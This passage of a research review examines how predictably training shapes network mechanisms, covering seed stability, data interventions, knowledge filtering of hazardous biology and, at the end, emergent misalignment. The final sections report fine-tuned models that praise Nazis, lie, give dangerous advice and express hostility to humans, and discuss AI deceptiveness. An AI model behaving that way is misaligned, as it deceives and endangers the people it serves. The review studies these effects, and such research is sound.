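A single direction accounted for 95% of the variation at the end of training, and any run with that property would give a long, thin map, so the shape of these maps is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The matching arrangement of the token types along and across the maps is better evidence, because it suggests that the heads divide up the work in a similar way, whichever heads do which part. The number of induction heads can still differ. When Wang and Murfet retrained the same design on unaltered data, most runs had one and some had two.

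### How many parts have a counterpart

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads without first deciding what to look for. They covered 26 designs, with 50 runs for each of the smaller ones and five for each the size of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. They recorded how strongly each head attended from every token to every earlier token in a set of prompts. They then found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run and averaged these similarities.

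In a typical eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. In deeper models it dipped further. In the later layers, heads without a good match tended to matter more to the model's predictions, though these correlations were small and noisy.

The figure of 0.70 is hard to interpret, because attention is never negative and even unrelated patterns overlap. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. On a prompt of *n* tokens, their similarity on this measure is

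√[(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / *n*]

if the first token attends to itself in both cases. This gives 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.54 for 10 and 0.30 for 50. On very short prompts, then, 0.70 might mean almost no match. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that fall could come from the measure. The dip in the middle layers is safer, since the comparison uses the same prompts at every depth.

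They also report that the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. That would explain how runs with different heads produce similar predictions. But they measured the residual stream with CKA, which has its own chance level, so its scores aren't on the same scale as those for the heads.

Individual neurons match much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five GPT-2 small models over five million tokens. They called a neuron universal if the correlation between its activity and that of some neuron in another model exceeded a randomised baseline by at least 0.5. By that standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% were at three quarters. The later figure rises to 11.3% with a margin of 0.4 and falls to 2.4% with a margin of 0.6. These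 percentages are averages over pairs of models, so the share of neurons with a counterpart in all five cannot be larger.

Two networks can share a feature without having matching neurons, because each can spread the feature over a different set of neurons. We therefore can't conclude that 94% of each model's computation is unique to it. Nandan and colleagues also found that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off the others. If this result holds up, the small shared part accounts for a large part of the models' computation.

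### Predictions that converge, diverge and converge again

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested whether runs make the same predictions, regardless of their internal mechanisms. They used five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, and compared the probabilities that each pair of runs gave to every possible next token at thousands of positions in ordinary text. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence went through four phases during training.

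| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, at least in larger models | Improving at using earlier parts of the text |

In the third phase, the runs' predictions became less alike even though every run was getting better at predicting the text. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models are predicting the next word, and only two of four words can come next, each with a probability of 50%. At first, both models give each of the four words 25%. Later, one model gives the two possible words 60% and 20%, and the other gives them 20% and 60%. Each model's loss has fallen from 1.39 to 1.06, but their predictions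 are no longer identical.

Runs of larger models converged again faster after diverging, while runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was best for common words and for grammatical words such as "the", and worst for nouns, verbs, adjectives and rare words. On rare words, the runs were further apart at the end of training than before it began.

The trend with size supports the convergence view, although it stops at 410 million parameters. If it continues, two large models that differ only in seed would make nearly the same predictions on ordinary text. They might still differ where there is little evidence, and rare words are the closest to such cases that this experiment measures. Dispositions may well show in unusual situations, but a rare word isn't an unusual situation, so this is a reason to test larger models, not a prediction about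 them.

### Walking from one solution to another

Another approach avoids the matching of parts and looks at the loss between two solutions. Take the finished weights of two networks, *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, and mix them in proportions α and 1 − α. If the mixtures all have low loss, the networks are *linearly mode connected*. Otherwise there is a *barrier*, whose height is the largest value over all α of

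*L*(α*w*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − α)*w*<sub>B</sub>) − [α*L*(*w*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − α)*L*(*w*<sub>B</sub>)]

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with weights *p* and *q*, output *pqx* and loss (*pq* − 1)² computes the same function at (2, ½) and (½, 2). Halfway between these solutions, both weights are 1.25, their product is about 1.56, and the loss is about 0.32. A curved path that keeps *pq* = 1 has no barrier. Researchers therefore try to undo such symmetries first, usually by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

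In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue that if a barrier remains after this, the networks use different mechanisms. They define a network's mechanisms by the input changes that don't raise its loss. If changing the background of a picture raises one network's loss but not the other's, the two differ in mechanism.

To test the idea, they added a small box to pictures of ten kinds of object, with its position indicating the kind. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box and did badly when its position was random, while networks trained without the box ignored it. Straight paths between the two kinds of network always crossed a barrier of higher loss, even after the neurons were reordered. Curved paths of low loss were easy to find, but the mechanism changed along them.

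The curved paths bear on an earlier argument for path dependence, that networks might settle into distinct stable solutions. They show that a network that relies on the box and one that relies on the object need not lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. The experiment doesn't test whether gradient descent would ever move along such a path.

These networks differed in their training data, so the experiment shows what a barrier can detect but not how often one separates networks that differ only in seed. Also, under this definition, two networks with different circuits count as the same if they ignore the same things, so the clock and pizza algorithms would count as one mechanism.

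Juneja and colleagues (2023) used this test to compare seeds in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model on the same classification task with different random seeds. The copies fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between two copies in the same cluster, but rose between copies in different clusters. The clusters also behaved differently on unusual sentences. Some relied on which words two sentences had in common, while others relied more on word order and grammar. This repeats the bracket result in a model that had already learned a great deal of English.

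### When a tiny change stops mattering

To find out when seeds can decide the outcome, Kwok and colleagues used barriers to measure how quickly a run's early sensitivity to tiny changes fades. In a small image classifier, a change only 0.01% as large as the starting weights produced a high barrier when made at the very beginning of training. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through. From halfway on, only a change about 10% as large as the starting weights produced any barrier.

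Reordering the neurons didn't lower these barriers. A better reordering might exist, but the runs separated by barriers also differed in their representations. Averaging the outputs of two runs improved accuracy more when their representations were less alike. So the runs seem to have learned somewhat different functions. Lubana and colleagues' networks relied on different features of the pictures, but nobody has shown that these runs did.

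Some settings made training less sensitive, including wider and shallower networks and a slower increase in step size at the start. Combining the two reduced the early sensitivity further but did not remove it, and weight decay increased it. Bali and colleagues found that an optimiser with a different form of weight decay made attention heads more alike across seeds, with almost no change in performance. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different kinds of network and address different questions. Networks from different runs could easily be separated by barriers and still contain similar parts.

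Later in training, when a run is less sensitive to small changes, a trainer needs a larger intervention to change the outcome, but its effect is easier to distinguish from noise.

Fine-tuning makes the answer somewhat less certain, because more pretraining doesn't always make a language model more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT from three points in its pretraining. On two of five tasks, the copies from the end of pretraining had the largest barriers. The researchers saw signs of the same pattern in a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on maths problems.

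### When the method merges or splits mechanisms

Any comparison between circuits assumes that researchers can find them. Researchers usually score how much each connection in the network contributes to the answers on many examples of a task, average each connection's scores across the examples, and keep the highest-scoring connections. They then check *faithfulness*, the share of the network's performance that remains when they disable all the other connections.

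Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this check can miss a mixture of mechanisms. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than having no circuit at all. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. When they ran the method on an even mixture of both tasks, it returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Those scores alone give no reason to suspect two mechanisms, but 98% of the circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

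The same can happen within what researchers call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit for finding the contents of a box had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the prompt, and 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

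All of these differences arose inside a single trained network, so two seeds could appear to have different circuits for a task merely because the researchers used slightly different prompts for each, or because the method kept different parts of the same mixture.

Applying a threshold to average scores can make two runs look more alike or less alike than they are. Suppose one run uses mechanism X on 80% of examples and Y on the rest, while another run does the reverse. If every connection scores 1 on an example that uses it and 0 otherwise, X's connections average 0.8 and Y's average 0.2 in the first run, and the reverse in the second. A researcher who keeps all connections above 0.1 finds X and Y in both runs and reports that the circuits are identical. With a threshold of 0.5, the same researcher finds only X in the first run and only Y in the second, and reports that the circuits have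 nothing in common.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples according to the connections the network uses on them before looking for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test. In a comparison of seeds, this would at least reveal differences in the proportion of examples in each group. It would also help to report how much circuits vary between prompts within one run, since a difference between seeds means little if it is no larger than this variation.

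The bracket experiment largely avoids the problem because the two rules give opposite answers on its test strings, whatever the circuits look like. Li and colleagues could choose such strings only because they knew both rules beforehand. They had not planned for the first-bracket rule, but found it because it happened to give a third pattern of answers on the same strings.

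## Does changing the training data change the mechanism?

Runs that differ only in seed show how much of a network's mechanism depends on chance. To find out what a trainer can control, researchers have to change the data, retrain from several seeds and compare the results. They have done this in detail for one circuit and for a few pairs of competing rules, nearly always in small networks. In larger models, they have mostly removed data to take away an ability, and the ability can disappear without the loss of any mechanism they could identify.

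### Turning a circuit up and down

Wang and Murfet tried to control the induction circuit in a three-million-parameter language model. They scored the tokens in the training text by how closely each token's susceptibilities across the heads matched the pattern associated with the circuit. The strongest-scoring tokens were mainly those that continue a repeated sequence. In an abstract about an enzyme, for instance, the tokens in the enzyme's name scored strongly only from the name's second appearance onwards. Wang and Murfet then trained new networks in which they multiplied the strongest-scoring tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds for each multiplier.

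At weight 0, almost no induction heads formed, and the heads' susceptibility to repeated sequences was about a tenth of its normal size. Training lasted about 20,000 steps, well past when the circuit normally forms, so weight 0 did more than briefly delay it. Weights of 2 and 4 made the circuit form earlier and work more strongly. Networks at weight 4 often had three induction heads, while most at weight 1 had one.

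These results are consistent with the view that data statistics determine what a network learns, because the induction circuit lowers the loss only on text that repeats itself, and at weight 0 most of that text no longer contributes to the loss. The experiment doesn't show that a trainer needs susceptibilities to adjust the circuit, since a simple search would also find repeated sequences. The method would be more valuable for a mechanism whose supporting text people can't identify by reading.

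Wang and Murfet also made two cruder changes, without using susceptibilities to choose the data. On a map of the same model's susceptibilities, Wang and colleagues had found that tokens in long runs of spaces formed a separate protrusion, the "spacing fin", where they were ordered by how many spacing tokens came before them. When Wang and Murfet shortened every run of spaces in the training text to a single space, the retrained model's map no longer had a coherent fin. When they turned about half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a similar fin appeared for brackets. The fins suggest that the model tracks the length of a run, but nobody has worked out the circuit behind them, so these two experiments show control over a measurement of structure rather than over a known mechanism.

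### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The bracket task is a harder test because counting brackets and checking their nesting fit the training strings equally well. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to change each solution's complexity, as measured by the local learning coefficient.

Wang and Murfet took 1,024 strings from the original training data and measured how extra weight on each would affect the complexity of trained networks. They compared the three networks that rejected the most test strings (all above 91%) with the three that rejected the fewest (at most 11%). Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and Wang and Murfet expected them to make nesting more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are ahead in the running count for more of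 the string than opening brackets are. They expected these strings to make counting more complex.

They generated thousands of new strings of each kind and used them to replace original strings labelled false. Both rules label all the new strings false, so the changed datasets still fit both rules. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of the test strings that a network rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 1 and one that follows the counting rule scores 0.

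| Training data | Example of an added string | False strings removed | Strings added | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | `(())()))` | 36,600 | 18,300, twice each | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | `))()())(` | 67,100 | 19,000, four times each | 0.497 |

With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. With the almost equal strings, more networks learned nesting than before, but many still didn't. Wang and Murfet attribute this weaker effect to almost equal strings being less rare to begin with. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 are almost equal. If the original false strings had similar proportions, the first dataset contained about 70 times as many almost nested strings as the original, and the second about 20 times as many almost equal strings.

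The almost nested strings also worked for the intended reason. When Wang and Murfet measured 15 existing networks on the new data, the nesting solution had become more complex and the counting solution had hardly changed. The almost equal strings worked too, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had intended. They made both solutions simpler, and simplified nesting more than counting.

The strings may explain why. In an almost nested string, the brackets go wrong only in the last two places, so a network that checks nesting has little evidence of a violation. In the almost equal example in the table, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at every position, so the string breaks the nesting rule throughout and the violation should be easy to detect. This explanation is a guess, but someone could have made it before training, and Wang and Murfet didn't get it from the susceptibilities.

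The unexpected route matters for predictability because if the almost equal strings had simplified counting more than nesting, they would have produced more counting networks. Guessing would get the direction right for both datasets one time in four, so the measured rise in nesting's complexity is better evidence for the theory than the two correct outcomes alone. The control runs used the original data rather than data with the same number of strings replaced at random, but a general effect of replacing strings couldn't easily explain why the two datasets moved the networks in opposite directions.

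### Sentences that decide a grammar rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found a similar effect in networks that turn statements into questions. The question examples, taken from an existing dataset by McCoy and colleagues, fit both a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb to the front) and a hierarchical rule (move the main clause's auxiliary to the front). The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where a clause interrupts the main clause (*centre embedding*). In a *right-branching* sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end, so both rules give the same question.

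The question examples contained no centre-embedded sentences, because these would have shown the networks which rule was correct. The other half of the training data was a copying task, in which the network only had to repeat a statement. Qin and colleagues varied the sentences in this task and trained 50 networks on each version, each with a different random seed. When the copied statements were all right-branching, or when there was no copying task, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When the copied statements were all centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule. All the networks answered ordinary test questions perfectly.

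So the deciding examples never showed the network how to form the difficult questions. Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to next-word prediction, which the networks also had to do while reading each statement. Nearby words are enough to predict a verb's form in a right-branching sentence, but in a centre-embedded one the subject may be several words back, with another subject and verb in between. Representing the sentence as a tree then helps with the prediction. A network that has learned to represent sentences this way for copying can apply it to questions.

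Small changes to the training data had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones, about 500 sentences out of 100,000 training examples, made networks noticeably less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements reliably learned the linear rule. With no centre-embedded statements, they followed neither rule and scored about 25%, roughly chance.

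By contrast, when Karkada and colleagues deleted all direct information about how months relate, the months still formed a circle because seasonal words carried the same information. In the grammar task, two rules fit the question examples equally well, and hardly anything else in the 72-word vocabulary could distinguish them. Whether a small edit matters seems to depend less on its size than on whether the remaining data already favour one answer.

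The variety of sentences mattered as well as their type. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 centre-embedded statements in the data and changed only how many sentence structures those statements used. With fewer than five structures, the networks mostly memorised the structures, applying the hierarchical rule to familiar ones but not to very different ones. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the general rule. Between about 5 and 20, the outcome varied from seed to seed. A trainer who adds thousands of examples built on the same few templates may teach the wanted behaviour only for those templates.

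### Why the seeds still split

According to the theory behind *Patterning*, even a modest difference in complexity should make nearly every network learn the same rule when trained on about 200,000 strings. This happened with the almost nested strings but not with the almost equal ones.

Suppose for simplicity that the mean accuracy equals the share of networks that check nesting. The almost equal strings then raised the odds of nesting from 0.45 to about 1. According to the theory's formula, that requires the gap between the two local learning coefficients to shift by only 0.065. An even split would require the two solutions to be almost exactly tied, even though the new data had simplified nesting far more than counting. A tie is possible, and a tiny difference in loss could also help produce one. But Li and colleagues found that seeds split under several settings, and each split would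 need its own coincidence.

A more likely explanation is that gradient descent doesn't choose between solutions as the theory assumes. Wang and Murfet count their results as evidence that it does, but the results support the prediction's direction much better than its size. The predicted size could be wrong in at least two ways.

The starting weights might lead a network towards one solution early in training, after which it can't easily reach the other. Changing the data would then change the share of starting points that lead to each solution, and this share could change gradually even if the theoretical odds changed enormously. Or the networks might still be moving between solutions when training stops, in which case the split would partly depend on how long they trained.

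Qin and colleagues found that the way a network generalises can change late in training. They trained for 300,000 steps and tested each network every 2,000. On the original question data, accuracy on ordinary questions reached 100% and stayed there, while accuracy on the unambiguous questions first fell to 0% in every run. In many runs it later rose, sometimes with large swings, and some runs never settled. When they trained on different mixes of centre-embedded and right-branching statements, every run that became stable ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on the unambiguous questions. The more evenly they mixed the two kinds of statement, the more runs remained unstable.

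It is unclear whether the bracket networks behave the same way. Wang and Murfet trained each network for only five passes through the data, so training some of them for much longer would be informative. If the even split persisted, early commitment would be the better explanation. If the networks gradually moved to one rule, the theory might describe the rule they move toward during training but not the rule they have when training ends.

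### Suppressing copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed induction in models with a billion parameters, more than 300 times the size of Wang and Murfet's, to see what else would disappear with it. *In-context learning* is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability improves at about the time the induction circuit forms, and an influential hypothesis held that the circuit's formation made much of it possible.

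They used a simple rule instead of measuring susceptibilities. Whenever a token and the one before it repeated a pair from earlier in the text, they left the prediction of that token out of the loss, though the model could still read the token. This rule removed 31.7% of the predictions. As a control, they trained another model for 5,000 steps with the same number of predictions removed at random.

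They tested copying with random token sequences that began to repeat, and in-context learning with 34 tasks that can't be solved by continuing a repeated sequence. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". In some tasks the right answer can still appear among the examples by accident, so they also ran a version that prevented this.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Repeats removed from the loss |
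|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Heads with an induction score above 80% (of 128) | 12 | 1 |

The randomly masked model copied with 93.5% accuracy, so the loss of copying was caused by which tokens were masked, not how many. Yet the model with little copying did about as well as the ordinary one on the 34 tasks, and better when the answer was absent from the examples. It also learned to do the tasks at about the same point in training. Other attention heads, which carry information about what the task is, formed in both models and remained important for these tasks. This kind of in-context learning normally develops together with the induction circuit, but it doesn't depend on the circuit forming in the usual way.

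Accuracy was low for both models, at around 5% on translation, so the comparison provides little evidence about harder tasks. The main results also come from one seed per condition, though two further runs with other seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Şahin and colleagues excluded every position where the token an induction head would have copied was right. This removed the reward for copying, and it also rewarded the model for not copying, because the copied token would have been wrong at every position that still counted. That probably explains why, of the ten heads whose attention most resembled that of induction heads, six made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Deleting the evidence for a mechanism can therefore teach a network the opposite mechanism, if the network can tell when the original would have applied.

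Some of the attention pattern also survived, and Şahin and colleagues traced part of it to the starting weights. Induction relies on earlier heads that record the previous token, and models also need these heads for other purposes, such as joining word pieces. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a layer with such a head, taken from a partly trained model, into an untrained one. The strongest induction score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest in the finished model. It may therefore be difficult to remove a mechanism completely through the data when some of its components have other uses, and the seed may influence which parts remain.

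### Removing knowledge instead of a circuit

Developers usually filter training data to keep a model from having some ability, without specifying which mechanism should be missing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public experiment of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text about biology that could also help someone cause harm. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A weaker version filtered the pretraining documents in the same way but kept flagged midtraining documents that a classifier judged harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the midtraining documents.

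The standard multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their performance on unrelated tests did not noticeably fall.

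The ignorance was also fairly durable. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then received safeguards in post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the main post-training safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged. This is what one would expect if post-training had only suppressed the knowledge while filtering had kept it from forming. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very much training for a determined attacker. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information alone explains the resistance, and argue that removing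 information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

Supplying the information in the prompt restored much of the filtered models' performance. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all answered well. The filtered models could still read technical biology, find the relevant statement and apply it to a question. Filtering had removed stored facts but left intact the mechanisms for using such facts. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore regain part of the ability without any change to its weights.

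This outcome is almost the reverse of the copying experiment, in which Şahin and colleagues suppressed a mechanism but an ability thought to depend on it survived. Trainers therefore can't conclude that a particular circuit is gone because a filter worked, or that the model has lost an ability because the circuit for it is missing. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how filtering affects the network's internal workings, and they released the filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could compare them.

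### Filtering at different scales

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If large training runs erased the effects of most interventions, filtering should have become less effective. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them.

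At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on medicine than the filtered ones did. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

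These models are small by current standards, and the trend depends on correctly identifying which tokens to filter. Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors made filtering much less effective, and that a stricter filter could compensate but would also remove more harmless text. A larger model might also learn more from whatever the filter misses.

Medical tokens were filtered out of training in two ways. In the first, the model could read them but never had to predict them, as in the copying experiment. In the second, a blank marker replaced them. After the second method, the largest models needed about four times as many fine-tuning tokens to match models trained on unfiltered data as they did after the first. The models had apparently learned something useful from reading the medical tokens as context.

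The filtered models still represented medicine well enough to recognise it, though they lacked the knowledge to answer questions about it. A simple classifier applied to their activations could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as it could in the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank with scale. The classifier did less well at separating neurology from infectious disease. The models seem to have learned that medical text was unfamiliar without learning much about its contents. This was enough for Rathi and Radford to train the model with blank markers to refuse medical questions, and it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did after the same training.

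### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works equally well for behaviour. Other groups had filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those groups, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

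Precise scientific facts may come from a small share of documents, so that a filter can remove most of the sources. A tendency such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may acquire it from many kinds of text. This hypothesis rests on a few studies with different models and filters. If it is right, the success of filtering biology is weak evidence about whether filtering text about AI could prevent a disposition such as deceptiveness.

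The effect of adding data may be harder to predict than the effect of removing it, even for facts. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the biology documents to contain false information and mixed them into midtraining, hoping the models would know even less about the subject. The documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on them often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test questions.

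Deceptiveness, like the induction circuit, may also depend on parts that a model needs for other things. To deceive people, a model has to estimate what they know and how they will react, and it needs the same estimates to teach or explain. No realistic filter would remove every text from which a model could learn to make these estimates. To make a model honest, a trainer would then have to influence how the model uses them, and none of these filtering experiments tested that kind of change.

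## Does a targeted change stay confined to its target?

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses what it has already learned, but it may also change behaviour far beyond what the training examples cover. The best-studied case is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Because the training data cover only one kind of behaviour, researchers can test directly whether fine-tuning changes others.

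### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

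Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request gives the assistant an innocent reason for the flaws, whereas unrequested flaws imply bad intentions.

The rate varies with the model and the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on insecure code made 4% of its general answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice made 20% to 26% of them misaligned.

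The training examples need not be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training models on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, described fine-tuning a model on 90 innocuous facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed Hitler's political views. A filter that checked each example separately would have passed them all, because the facts identify Hitler only in combination, and only to a model that already knows his biography.

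Before publishing the insecure-code result, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing (2025) quotes Evans's announcement that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this pre-registered survey that experts failed to predict the effect. The survey is useful evidence because many people called the result obvious once they had seen it. But Evans described it to 80,000 Hours as a "little survey", and it measured surprise at a single discovery. Researchers can now predict that bad medical advice will probably have broad effects, but only because experiments have shown this in many models.

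### The narrow solution exists but does not last

The training data seem to allow a much narrower outcome, where the model gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. Soligo and colleagues tried to produce such a model and found it surprisingly difficult.

A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. It still became broadly misaligned when the training data included five examples of good advice from other subjects for every bad medical one, which should have taught it to limit the bad behaviour to medicine. With twelve good examples for every bad one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. None of the mixtures taught the narrow behaviour well without the broad one.

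What worked was a direct penalty on changed behaviour elsewhere:

*L* = *L*<sub>medical</sub> + β·*D*<sub>KL</sub>

Here *L*<sub>medical</sub> is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on examples from other subjects. β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

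With a weaker penalty, some models also scored 0% on the general questions. But when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned change in the weights, these models became broadly misaligned. They had learned the general behaviour, but too weakly for it to show. The models trained with the strong penalty did not become broadly misaligned under the same scaling.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

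- For *efficiency*, they scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the weights.
- For *stability*, they replaced a learned change *x* with √(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*, where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
- For *significance*, they measured how much a change of a given size altered the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general solution altered them more.

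The stability test is loosely related to the local learning coefficient. Loss and complexity, the two terms in the formula for the odds between two solutions, therefore both seem to favour the general solution. However, Soligo and colleagues warn that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise.

The narrow medical model became broadly misaligned when the penalty was removed and training on the bad advice continued. In the toy network, by contrast, the boundary survived 5,000 steps after a brief penalty. The medical model had no separate stable state to remain in, and further training led it to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution eventually moved it to the narrow one. In these experiments, the outcome depended on the current training objective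 and hardly at all on what the model had learned first.

Changing how training proceeds didn't help much either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None improved broad alignment without raising the training loss.

Soligo and colleagues could, however, obtain a narrow model with a very small dataset, by repeating about four examples many times, or between 15 and 25 when fine-tuning could change more weights. Similarly, Qin and colleagues had found that networks trained on very few sentence structures applied a grammatical rule only to familiar ones. Variety in the harmful examples may therefore help make the effect broad. But models trained on the small datasets also learned the bad advice much less well, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

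### Why would being worse in general lower the loss?

General misalignment could plausibly be the simpler solution, but it is less clear why it would also fit the medical examples better, since both solutions give bad medical advice.

One possible explanation is that the narrow solution needs a gate, a condition such as "if the question is medical", and the loss heavily punishes any failure of the gate. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives the training answer's next token a probability of 60% every time, for a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The narrow model gives it 65% on the 95% of examples where its gate works, but only 1% on the rest. Its average loss is

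0.95 × 0.43 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.64

so it does better on almost every example and still has the higher loss. The trouble with this account is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A gate could also err on the side of opening too often, which would cost nothing on the medical data and still wouldn't lead the model to invite Hitler to dinner.

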